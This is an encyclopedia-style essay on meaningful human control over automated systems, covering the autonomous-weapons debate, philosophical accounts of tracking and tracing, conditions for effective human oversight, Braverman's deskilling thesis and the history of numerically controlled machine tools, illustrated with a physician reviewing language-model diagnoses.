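# Meaningful Human Control over Automated Systems: Deskilling, Loss of Situation Awareness and Language-Model Decision Support

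## What it means for a person to control an automated system

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out all or part of a task that a person did or could do. A person, called the operator, usually still works with the machine, supervises it or takes over from it. Operators include pilots, machinists and physicians. They usually have formal authority over the system and often take the blame when it fails. Since the 1950s, sociologists of work and researchers in human factors (the study of how people perform with equipment) have examined whether operators can actually direct the systems they are in charge of. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers now discuss this question under the name "meaningful human control", which means control good enough that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons and that others can fairly hold a person responsible for it.

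Suppose a language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to text, is used in a busy emergency department. It processes a patient's notes, blood results and scan report, then drafts a diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons. Under the hospital's rules, the diagnosis counts only once a physician signs it. An arrangement in which a system informs or recommends while a person formally decides is called decision support. The physician has four minutes, the draft reads well, and she signs it. She might have signed even if the draft had named a different disease. If so, her signature added only a name to the decision. What would have to be true of her, the software and the hospital for her signature to be more than a formality?

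### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper in which Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, criticised its government's policy on autonomous weapons. A defence minister had just promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet officials in the same ministry had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that reports a target to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. They thought such an attack would be legal if the system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 pointed out that a human sets some parameters of any mission, even one that a fully autonomous weapon carries out, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes very little. It asked for meaningful control over each individual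 attack, which it said had three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposed a particular target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

People traditionally described the human role as "in the loop", where the system waits for a person's approval, or "on the loop", where the person watches and can step in. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that the newer phrase "meaningful human control" seemed an improvement because "control" is more precise than the image of a loop and "meaningful" draws attention to the quality of the control. Smith (2016),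 writing in a law journal, likewise complained that casual talk of humans in the loop obscures which system is meant.

A person can be in the loop of an automated system without controlling it in any meaningful way. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe someone in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no information about the target or the consequences. Article 36 (2016) makes the same point in its demand for meaningful human control, which rests on two premises. The first is that most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control. The second is that pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompting, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not count as control in any substantive sense.

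The hurried physician is close to the position of the person with the light bulb, but relying on a machine is not enough to put her there. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range and whose only information about the target comes from sensors and computers. The two still regard the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines those readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation and judges whether the attack is lawful. For the same reason they rejected a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Soldiers have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. Physicians, too, have long signed diagnoses based on laboratory instruments whose workings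 they could not explain in detail. The physician's control depends on whether she has enough other information, about the patient and about the model's weaknesses, to judge the model's suggestion.

How much control is enough remains an open question. Article 36 chose the word "meaningful" partly to signal that states still had to negotiate a definition, and Horowitz and Scharre warned that without one the phrase could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace its spread from weapons to AI in general and find no universally accepted definition. Diplomats have not produced one either. On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum where states have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, closed without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference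 falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States and Russia were among the opponents, and an expert group will now spend two years drafting a text whose legal force is undecided. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the phrase, in the full title of its statement from the same week, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to name what it wants such a text to protect.

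### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), the most influential attempt at a definition, builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of moral responsibility for ordinary human actions. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which places two conditions on the mechanism that produced the action. First, the mechanism must respond to reasons, which means that if there were a strong reason to do otherwise, it would recognise that reason and act on it in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobe who knows he ought to help someone in the street but cannot make himself leave the house lacks such a mechanism. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, which means that the person has taken responsibility for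 it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and cannot blame the coin afterwards, whereas a victim of brainwashing does not own the resulting decisions in this way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include any machine a person acts through. In the hospital, it comprises the physician, the language model and the screen between them. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing.

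Tracking is the condition that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The sense of "responds" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which being right is not enough: a belief tracks a fact only if the believer would have believed otherwise had the fact been otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that has learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorts new photographs without error. Its output, however, depends on snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures contained and the husky pictures did not. A husky in the snow would come out as a wolf. To track the difference between the animals, the classifier would have to satisfy two conditionals:

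- if the picture showed a wolf, against any of a great variety of backgrounds, the output would be "wolf";
- if the picture showed another animal, against the same variety of backgrounds, the output would not be "wolf".

A diagnostic model could fail in the same way. If its suggestions depended on which ward had ordered the scan, because the sickest patients happen to be there, it might seem very accurate until the hospital rearranged its wards. The condition also requires a system to respond to moral reasons. If a dying patient wants no more invasive tests, the physician has a moral reason against the usual next step, and a system that recommends the step anyway does not track that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect responsiveness; the necessary degree varies with the setting, and they would demand more of a robot in health care than of one in a shop.

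The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person who properly understands the system and their own responsibility. The standard example is a drunk driver. When she crashes, she is too drunk to respond to reasons, but she is still responsible because the crash traces back to her earlier choice to drink when she knew she would drive. If somebody had slipped a drug into her tea, the crash would trace back to that person instead.

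An automated system's actions may trace back to many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that at least one of them must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. They describe how a group of well-meaning people can fail this test. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, since they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the group lacks the responsible person it needs. The same could easily happen in the hospital, if the engineers know how often the model errs on rare diseases and the physician accepts full responsibility for the diagnosis without knowing this.

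Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both, and is guilty for that reason.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can satisfy tracking without responding to its operator's reasons, as long as it responds to the relevant reasons of other people along the chain, such as designers, programmers or legislators. Tracing does not protect the operator either, since the person with the proper understanding may be a designer. The hospital's model could follow national guidelines faithfully, and its engineers could understand it thoroughly and accept responsibility for it, while the software files the suggested diagnosis whatever the physician types. Both conditions could then hold even though the physician has no control over the system.

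One reply is to accept the consequence. A self-driving car ought to obey society's traffic rules, not its driver's private interpretation of them. People can also exercise control at a distance. In the weapons debate, Mark Roorda has argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch keep sufficient control, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Peter Asaro and others insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that distance alone does not destroy control, but they doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand such weapons well enough. Wood also defends some weapons that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time. This reply is persuasive for the car but fits the physician badly, because a hospital that requires her signature assumes that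 her judgement adds something.

Another reply restores the operator's role. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed arranging reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. When a car steers right, a proximal reason is that the driver intends to leave the motorway, and a more distal one is that the driver plans to get home and be rested for work the next day. The system should respond to reasons at both ends of the scale, and the proximal ones will often be the operator's.

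Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that tracking should mean tracking normative reasons rather than intentions and plans. Normative reasons are facts that count in favour of acting, whereas motivating reasons are the beliefs and desires that move a person to act. Someone who carries an umbrella in the false belief that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry it but no normative one. Veluwenkamp holds that theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's must concern normative reasons, because even an addict acts on motivating reasons but cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. In the hospital, a model that adapted its suggestions to the physician's mistaken hunch would be tracking her motivating reasons, and the patient would be worse off.

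This correction makes it hard to say whose reasons the system tracks. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, reasons are agent-neutral, which means that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else. That a drug would harm the patient counts against giving it, whether the physician, the designer or a regulator is considering it. If all reasons are like this, none belongs to the operator in particular, and we cannot tell who is responsible for a system by finding that it tracks them. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. The first is to deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would put the account at odds with many moral theories. The second is to return to motivating reasons, which would give up the support of the theories of responsibility from which the account started. The third, which he finds most plausible, is to stop using tracking to assign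 responsibility and rely on tracing alone.

His proposal separates the question of how well a system responds to good reasons from the question of who answers for it, which the original account treated as one. It does little for the operator, because responsibility can still trace back to a designer. Tracking and tracing are better suited to judging a whole arrangement of people and machines than to judging one person's position within it. The physician's case requires further conditions that apply to her.

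### Four conditions for the person in charge

Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people monitor, correct, override or stop an automated system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say its main purpose is to reduce risk, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

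Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They call a stop button that does not work a pseudo-option, and the same goes for an override that nobody would act on. Liu and Xu apply the same requirement to a diagnostic tool. A physician who disputes its conclusion must be able to change it, and the change must take effect.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. The physician needs to know roughly what the model is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would follow if she did. Sterz and colleagues note that physicians with substantial expertise in a disease are better able to notice a system's wrong diagnoses. Seeing the model's answer first can reduce this access, because people then tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it.

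Self-control means the person can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out. It fails when someone is severely short of sleep or has a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, so it depends partly on how managers design the job.

Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, in this case a real wish to prevent harm. A person may lack them out of ill will, but ordinary working conditions can have a similar effect. An operator who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because they have no good explanation for overriding it. Conflicting roles can also weaken fitting intentions. The physician's job has such a conflict built in, since she uses the model to get through her patients and is also supposed to check it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design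 of such jobs and suggests that more satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop people who have conflicting interests.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, and effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a given setting requires. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people notice when a condition is missing. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These self-reports do not measure what anyone could have prevented.

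The conditions also help to sort the ways in which operators lose control, since each way does its damage at a different point.

| Mechanism | What happens | Conditions it mainly attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of decisions | Managers or designers settle in advance what the operator used to decide | Causal power |
| Deskilling of a job | A redesign leaves the job with less need for skill and less discretion | Causal power, later epistemic access |
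| Leftover tasks | The machine does the routine work; the operator watches and handles emergencies | Self-control, epistemic access |
| Automation bias | The operator follows advice in place of searching for and weighing the evidence | Epistemic access |
| Complacency | The operator checks the system less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has long worked well | Self-control, fitting intentions |
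| Loss of situation awareness | The operator no longer perceives what is going on, understands it or anticipates what comes next | Epistemic access |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | The operator takes over slowly or badly from a machine that has been doing the task | Causal power, epistemic access |
| Skill decay | The operator loses an ability through lack of practice | Causal power, epistemic access |
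| Failure to acquire skill | A beginner never learns to do the task that the system does | Epistemic access |

The boundaries are not sharp. Sterz and colleagues list automation bias as a threat to self-control and intentions as well as to knowledge. Their definition does not include competence, but they doubt that an incompetent person could satisfy it, so a loss of skill undermines control by weakening the other conditions. An operator who is blamed even though the conditions were not met is what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

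### Two older lines of research

Most of the evidence on these mechanisms comes from research on subjects other than autonomous weapons or language models. Sociologists of work studied power over the task in machine shops and offices, including who decides how to do the work and how fast, and what happens to those decisions when an employer brings in a machine. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the central book in this literature, presents automation as one of the ways managers separated the planning of work from its execution. A worker in that position may be fully capable of making a decision but have no chance to, because someone else has already made it.

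Human-factors researchers, many of them psychologists and engineers, asked whether operators can still perform the task. The pilots and control-room staff they studied usually had the authority to intervene, but the researchers doubted whether someone who has watched a machine for hours can notice a fault, understand it and take over in time. Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known statement of this doubt in 1983. It has since been raised in the weapons debate, where a post on the ICRC's blog (2018) praised the lists of requirements for meaningful human control but questioned whether people could ever meet them, given the limits of human cognition.

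Neither the sociologists nor the human-factors researchers used the phrase "meaningful human control", and treating their findings as evidence about it is a later interpretation. Still, their findings fit the conditions of Sterz and colleagues fairly closely. The sociologists mostly studied causal power, while the human-factors researchers mostly studied epistemic access and self-control.

The word "deskilling" has a different meaning in each tradition. In sociology, it means redesigning a job so that it requires less skill and allows less discretion. In medicine and psychology, it means a person's loss of ability. Either can happen without the other. If an employer moves the programming of a lathe from the machinist to an office, the machinist's job is deskilled immediately, though the machinist has lost no ability. A physician may keep full authority over decisions but find, after some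 years of good suggestions from an automated system, that she can no longer make the diagnosis alone.

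## How automation moved decisions from workers to managers

In the decades after the Second World War, many American employers moved the programming of machine tools from machinists to office staff. The best-known explanation comes from Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith and steel fitter before he became a publisher. He thought managers had begun taking decisions away from workers in the 1880s, with stopwatches and written instructions, and that the new machines only finished the process.

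### Taylor's planning office

An employer who hires someone for a day buys that person's capacity to work, which Marxists call labour power, rather than a fixed amount of work. How much work the employer gets depends on decisions the worker makes hour by hour. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), which applies Braverman's theory to research on human-computer interaction, uses the term "control imperative" for the resulting pressure on managers to keep turning paid time into effort.

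Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", was a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company, where the machinists worked slowly on purpose. Employers who paid by the piece tended to cut the price once workers sped up, and Taylor admitted to friends in the shop that in their place he would hold back too. He had trouble stopping them because they knew far better than he did how long a job should take. He estimated that their combined knowledge and skill was ten times his own.

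Taylor's remedy began with collecting what the workers knew. A machinist at a lathe had to choose the speed, the depth of cut, the shape of the tool, whether to use a coolant and more, and Taylor counted twelve such variables. Starting in 1880, he spent twenty-six years studying how they interact, recording at least 30,000 tests that cut more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel into shavings. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step of a job, and his machinists had to follow it instead of their own experience.

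The knowledge then stayed in an office. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," Taylor wrote. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, in which one group decides what to do and how, and another does it. He preferred the phrase to "mental and manual labour" because employers can divide office work in the same way, with some clerks planning and others carrying out the plan. When a committee of the House of Representatives pressed Taylor on his system, he said workers could not develop the science of their own work because they had the intelligence but not the time or money for experiments, and anyone who found a quicker method would want to keep it secret. Braverman took the point about money as an admission that ownership, not ability, determined who did the planning.

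Finally, the office turned the knowledge into orders for the shop. Most workers received a written card, prepared at least a day ahead, that specified the task, the method and the time allowed. Taylor did not use cards for very simple work. Loading pig iron at Bethlehem Steel involved only decisions about timing, and a man with a watch made them. He stood over a labourer, whom Taylor called Schmidt, and told him when to lift a bar and when to sit down. By Taylor's own figures, Schmidt loaded 47½ tons a day, compared with the gang's previous average of 12½, and his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85.

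Once a planner has written down every step in advance, a machine can take the place of Taylor's instruction card. Braverman points out that a person can control a machine without standing next to it. Even a device as primitive as a conveyor belt lets a manager set the pace of a whole line of workers from elsewhere. He saw the program tape of an automatic machine tool as the final form of Taylor's card, since the machine follows it directly.

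Besides control, managers wanted lower wage costs. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician, observed in 1832 that an employer who divides a job into parts can pay for skill only in the parts that need it. Taylor said openly that his system would reach its full potential only when cheaper men ran almost all the machines. Both motives usually led to the same decisions, so it is hard to tell which one drove a particular manager.

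### Two ways to automate a machine tool

In *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued 2011), the historian David Noble describes a case in which engineers built two kinds of machinery, one that took decisions away from workers and one that left those decisions with them.

In 1947 Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record-playback, a system that automated machining without a computer or programmer. A machinist made the first part by hand, or guided a stylus around a template, while the equipment recorded the movements on magnetic tape. On playback, motors repeated the movements to within a thousandth of an inch. The recording included small adjustments that a machinist makes without thinking, such as those that compensate for tool wear.

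Numerical control starts from the engineering drawing. The Parsons company and then the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it with US Air Force money, and MIT demonstrated a milling machine in 1952. A programmer in an office works out from the drawing where the tool should go, how fast it should move, how deep it should cut and when the coolant should run. A clerk punches these numbers into a tape, and the machine follows the tape. Because the tape doesn't depend on a machinist's movements, a programmer can also specify shapes that nobody could cut by hand. This mattered to the Air Force, which wanted very complex aircraft parts.

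Machinists had no say in the choice between the two systems. GE's engineers did all the test machining themselves, and Holmes recalled that they did not tell the union about the project. The decision lay with GE's managers, the machine-tool builders who bought its controls, and the Air Force. Harry Palmer, Holmes's superior, remembered that GE stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, when it accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment.

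Their reasons were mixed. Visitors to the demonstrations thought the cabinet of some two hundred electronic tubes was too complicated for a shop floor. They complained that the system copied any error in the template and that its motors introduced inaccuracies in both recording and playback. GE also sold only to machine-tool builders, so the small workshops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it. But several people who had been involved told Noble that control was a major reason. Earl Troup of GE's applications group said that with record-playback, "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", including control of speeds, the number of cuts and output. Orrin Livingston, the engineer who oversaw the project, said managers liked numerical control because they could write down what they wanted and have it done without having to argue. GE had reason to care about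 control because it had just lost a strike of about two months. After the strike, a vice-president, Lemuel Boulware, resolved that employees must never again think they were "in the driver's seat".

Much of this testimony consists of recollections from decades later, and Noble gathered it for a book he intended as a contribution to the labour movement. Record-playback never received anything like the Air Force's investment in its rival, so nobody can say how well it would have performed. It was also not designed to benefit machinists. Palmer called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because a firm could record the best of them and hire lower-paid people to run the tapes. Noble replies that every new part needed a new recording. He argues, while admitting that this is speculation, that firms would therefore still have depended on skilled machinists and might have let them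 keep the programming.

### Who controlled the machines in practice

Managers who bought numerical control mostly meant to use it as Braverman describes. Earl Lundgren studied seven firms in the American Midwest in 1969 and found that all of them intended to move as much planning as they could from the shop to the office. At Boeing, a machinist who was used to planning whole jobs from a drawing moved to a numerically controlled mill and felt that other people had made all the decisions for him. The company had fitted the machine with a switch for signalling the office when he wanted permission to go to the toilet.

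But the tapes contained mistakes, castings arrived rough, and tools wore down. John Glavin, who ran a boring mill at Westinghouse, once had a tape of eighty positions that skipped the fortieth. Getting the programmer to correct it would have taken about two hours, so he put in the missing step himself. He had made a point of understanding the tapes after one of them moved the table while a drill was still deep in the metal, and the two-pound drill flew fifty feet down the shop.

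Because operators had to deal with such problems, the machines had an override dial that could slow the cut below the programmed rate, which gave operators back some control over the pace. At TRW, a manufacturer in Cleveland, supervisors found the dials throughout the plant set at 80 per cent on every shift. Some managers wanted to lock the dials, but others knew that the quality of the parts would fall. They eventually programmed the machines to run at 120 per cent, so that with the dial at 80 per cent they ran at 96 per cent. Hamilton Standard, an aircraft-parts maker in Connecticut, installed switches that secretly disconnected the override, so that an operator who turned it down only thought he had slowed the machine. The disconnected dial was what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".

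Workers sometimes won formal control as well. In 1960 General Motors gave the programming of a tape-controlled drill in Detroit to a production engineer. The United Auto Workers objected, and the following year an arbitrator ruled that programming was a modern version of the planning that toolmakers had always done, so the work should stay with them. Noble calls this a rare victory. A similar effort at Ford failed a few years later.

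At its aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, GE first put operators of numerically controlled lathes two pay grades below those on ordinary lathes, on the theory that the instructions on the tape replaced the operator's judgment. It gave way only after a 28-day strike in 1965. Meanwhile, the new machines produced a great deal of scrap and often stood idle. Some operators said that if the company treated them like button-pushers, they would work like button-pushers. In 1968 GE started the Pilot Program, which made a group of operators responsible for scheduling and other tasks, with far less supervision. In 1975 it agreed with the union to phase the programme out and brought the foremen back. Machine use and quality then fell, according to Noble, who concluded that GE had put power ahead of profit. His conclusion depends on his belief that the programme had paid for itself, but a GE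 manager told the former participants that it had failed.

Across these plants, formal authority over the cutting mostly moved to the office, but operators kept some informal authority because the machines were unreliable. Managers could not take away the override without spoiling parts. Better tapes and sturdier electronics would have weakened the operators' position even if the rules had stayed the same.

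### Control, consent and profit

Andrew Friedman, in *Industry and Labour* (1977), objected that managers can choose strategies other than close direction. They may also grant what he called responsible autonomy, giving workers discretion and status in the hope that they will use both for the firm's benefit. GE's Pilot Program fits this description well. Braverman's defenders reply that employers can withdraw this autonomy. John Bellamy Foster, in his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, holds that employers allow participation as long as it does not threaten central authority or the aim of lowering labour costs. The end of the Pilot Program supports his view. Even so, the Lynn operators exercised real discretion for several years, and a theory of who controls a machine has to account for that.

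Other critics thought that Braverman ignored how workers themselves saw their work. Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in an engine factory in the Chicago area and described in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) how the operators treated their piece-rate quotas as a game. Beating the quota took skill and relieved the boredom, and by playing, the operators cooperated with an arrangement they had not chosen. Anderson, Ling and Brophy, in their *Introduction* to a fiftieth-anniversary collection on Braverman, cite Burawoy's complaint that Braverman dealt only with the objective side of work. A speaker in a *Symposium on Braverman* suggested that consent might come easily because capitalist control hides the surplus it secures. A wage hides how much of the day's work goes to the employer, whereas every peasant could see the rent that a feudal lord took.

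Foster answers that Braverman deliberately left workers' consciousness out of the book. The omission matters less for understanding control than for predicting strikes, because people who willingly go along with decisions made elsewhere are still not making them. A physician who signs a language model's draft without thinking has no more control if they welcome the draft than if they resent it.

In *Contested Terrain* (1979), Richard Edwards distinguished several forms of control. A boss may give orders in person, a machine or assembly line may set the pace (technical control), or a large firm may rely on written rules, job grades and promotion ladders (bureaucratic control). His scheme corrects Braverman's emphasis on Taylor but is mostly consistent with the mechanism Braverman described, since written rules can also move a decision from the person doing the work to someone in an office.

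A more damaging objection is that managers choose technology for profit and give little thought to control. One researcher went into American manufacturing firms expecting to see what Braverman had described, but reports in *The forces of production, lean production and management* that most managers were not preoccupied with controlling labour or speeding it up. Many were training workers to do more than one job. Firms also had ordinary commercial reasons to buy the machines. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, which covers 1970 to 2010, found that industries more exposed to computer-controlled tools increased output per worker and employed fewer production workers. The study compares industries with more and less computer control, not two designs of automatic machine, so it does not settle the dispute over record-playback. It also found that union members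 escaped the job losses, so the effects depended on workers' bargaining position as well as on the technology.

Noble's choice of industries drew criticism too. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die software company, conceded that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting. But Kuttner wrote that such firms owned fewer than 10 per cent of the numerically controlled machines in use, and that most of the effect was in small job shops, where the technology did the opposite of deskilling workers. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired the history but did not believe that automation almost inevitably oppresses people.

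Noble himself rejects that inevitability. His preface says that technology "does not necessitate". Braverman wrote that nothing practical prevented a skilled machinist from doing the programming as well as the cutting. The job shops support this, but they count against his further claim that employers almost never allow it. Managers often wanted control because they expected it to increase profits. Bethlehem Steel asked GE for an automatic grinding machine because its operators decided among themselves how many rolls to finish in a day. The machine-tool history is good evidence that managers cared who set the pace, but much weaker evidence that they would have given up money for control.

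Some critics attack a claim Braverman did not make. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2024) objects that many readers reduce his argument to the thesis that work becomes steadily simpler, which he thought too crude, and Foster makes the same point. Braverman accepted that the average scientific content of work was rising, but argued that it was becoming concentrated in the hands of a minority. Whether jobs overall now need more or less skill is a separate question from who makes the decisions.

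### Who sets the terms for a language model

Braverman argued that much white-collar work was changing in the same way as manual work, as *Defending Marx and Braverman* notes. Language models give employers several new ways to take over decisions that professionals used to make. An employer can write standing instructions that the model receives before anything an employee types. It can also supply templates for the output, set quotas on the assumption that everyone uses the tool, and specify when an employee may depart from the model's answer.

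Suppose that administrators in the emergency department have the model's draft diagnosis appear before the physician has written anything, schedule four minutes per patient, and require her to file an explanation whenever she rejects a draft. She used to decide for herself where to start, how long to spend and when to disagree, and each rule takes one of those decisions from her. Edwards would call the first two rules technical control and the third bureaucratic control. Now suppose instead that she opens the model when she wants a second opinion, writes her own instructions to it and discards the answer freely. The software could be identical in both cases, so who is in control depends on the terms on which the hospital uses it.

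Recent workplace research describes many people whose position is closer to the second case. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a systematic review of changes that practitioners made to their own jobs, found them doing what it calls "AI managerial labor". They wrote prompts, supplied context, checked and reworked the output, and adjusted settings to control when the model took part in their work. Some used only open-source models to keep their data private. One said they had to read and validate everything because they did not trust the AI. A designer moved images back and forth between the model and Photoshop to repair them. These workers do much of the planning and the machine does much of the execution, which is almost the reverse of Taylor's arrangement.

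Braverman's theory fits these cases poorly, but it is less clear how strongly they count against it. Because the review covers changes led by practitioners, most of its cases will involve practitioners who are in control, and it cannot show how often employers impose the tool instead. Directing a model also gives workers less power than directing their own work would. Someone may write every prompt and still have no influence over the deadline, or over whether the time saved is used to improve the work or to produce more.

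*Beyond Replacement or Augmentation* (2025) shows some of these limits in its study of how creative workers divide tasks between themselves and generative AI. The workers decided what part the tool would play, but only within the assumptions and constraints of their organisations. Even when they used it to make templates, the most automated use in the study, they had to account for the recipient's brand and concerns about AI. A designer who makes a template for others also does some of the planning for their work. Conception can therefore move to a colleague as well as to a manager, a possibility Braverman gives little attention.

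Designers and similar professionals had considerable discretion before language models arrived. The theory implies that decisions would shift most from workers to managers in jobs that employers had already divided into steps and measured, such as routine clerical work. Evidence is still thin on who sets quotas and permitted departures in those jobs, and *Labor, Capital, and Machine* mainly offers a framework for studying this rather than a count of what firms do.

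Taylor had to extract workers' knowledge by observation and experiment. Developers train a language model on text people have written, including a great deal by experts, and a firm can add its own records. In this respect the model resembles record-playback more than numerical control, since it starts from traces of skilled performance and may reproduce habits that the experts never put into words.

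Taylor's slide rule gave his planning office rules that it could read and revise. A hospital that buys a language model gets no such rules. The model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical parameters, usually on a developer's computers, and the administrators who tell staff to follow its drafts may understand the reasons for a particular draft no better than the staff do. They can separate the conception of work from its execution without having conceived the work themselves. They also lack the monopoly on knowledge that Braverman thought essential to Taylor's system, because a physician can put the same question to a model on her own phone. Any control the hospital gains over her comes mainly from its rules about the time and order of her work and about departures from the drafts.

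Record-playback would also have kept employers dependent on machinists, because each tape made only one part. A language model can draft a diagnosis for a patient unlike any in its training data, so an employer has less need to consult experts for each new case. The employer still needs experts to catch the model's mistakes, and that same need gave the machinists at TRW their control over the override. Those machinists could hear a tool chatter and measure a finished part, but a wrong diagnosis in a well-written paragraph gives no such physical sign. Physicians have little bargaining power if nobody sees their corrections.

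## Whether automation lowers or raises the skill a job requires

Braverman's book set off a long argument about whether automation makes work less skilled. The participants were often arguing about different things. Some meant the skill a job demands, some the skill of the person who holds it, and others the mix of skilled and unskilled jobs in the economy. These can move in opposite directions.

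Suppose a plant employs 80 operators, whose job takes 10 months to learn, and 20 technicians, whose job takes 40. The average job takes (80 × 10 + 20 × 40) ÷ 100 = 16 months to learn. New machines then simplify both jobs, cutting the learning time to 8 months for operators and 35 for technicians. The plant also changes its staff to 50 operators and 50 technicians, which brings the average to (50 × 8 + 50 × 35) ÷ 100 = 21.5 months. The average has risen by about a third, even though both jobs have become easier. An operator who stayed through the change is as able as he was before.

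In *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, Adler (1990) gave each occupation in the United States a fixed score for the schooling it required, using ratings from 1950, and varied only the number of people in it. The average schooling required rose from 10.3 years in 1900 to 11.2 in 1970. Over that period, farm labourers and their foremen fell from 17.7 to 1.3 per cent of the employed, while professional and technical workers rose from 4.3 to 14.5 per cent. Since Adler held the scores fixed, all these jobs could have become somewhat simpler without reversing the rise. Autor, Levy and Murnane measured both the shift between occupations and the change within them from 1970 to 1998. Overall, they found that demand fell for routine tasks and rose for non-routine mental ones, mostly in industries that used computers heavily.

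### Bright's factories

For *Automation and Management* (1958), James Bright of the Harvard Business School studied how jobs change as machinery improves. He examined thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the day, including a Ford engine plant, a bakery, an oil refinery and a coal mine. He graded each operation on a seventeen-level scale, from bare hands to machines that adjust themselves, and asked what each level required of the operator. Braverman relied heavily on Bright's results.

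| Level of mechanisation | Who or what controls the work | Skill required of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker, with bare hands, a hand tool or a powered tool | Rises |
| 5–8 | The machine guides the tool but still depends on the worker | Some skills rise, the total falls |
| 9–11 | The machine signals what it needs | Most skills fall |
| 12–17 | The machine changes its own action | Falls steeply, in many respects to nothing |

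Bright called the resulting curve a "hump". A metalworker using a file needs dexterity. With a hand-guided power tool he needs more skill, because he must know how to adjust and direct a complex machine. From level 5 up, the machine guides the tool, and a less knowledgeable "machine operator" can start it, feed it and inspect the work. At the top of the scale, the operator mostly patrols.

Bright found that automation increased the need for skilled repair workers less than most people assumed. One plant had 700 maintenance workers, of whom 80 were electricians, and its engineer needed only three or four competent electronic repairmen per shift. Some plants enlarged their maintenance staff considerably. But in the most automatic small refinery in the country, maintenance workers made up 21 per cent of the workforce, against 50 to 60 per cent in conventional ones, partly because automation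 can reduce the amount of machinery. Bright, who was not a critic of management, worried that employers would demand education that the jobs did not need, and pay too much for it.

He presented the hump as a "suggested average experience", and it is no firmer than that. He rated knowledge, dexterity, decision-making and other contributions separately. Adler and Borys (1994) point out in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work* that researchers who broke work down this way had no method for weighing one skill against another.

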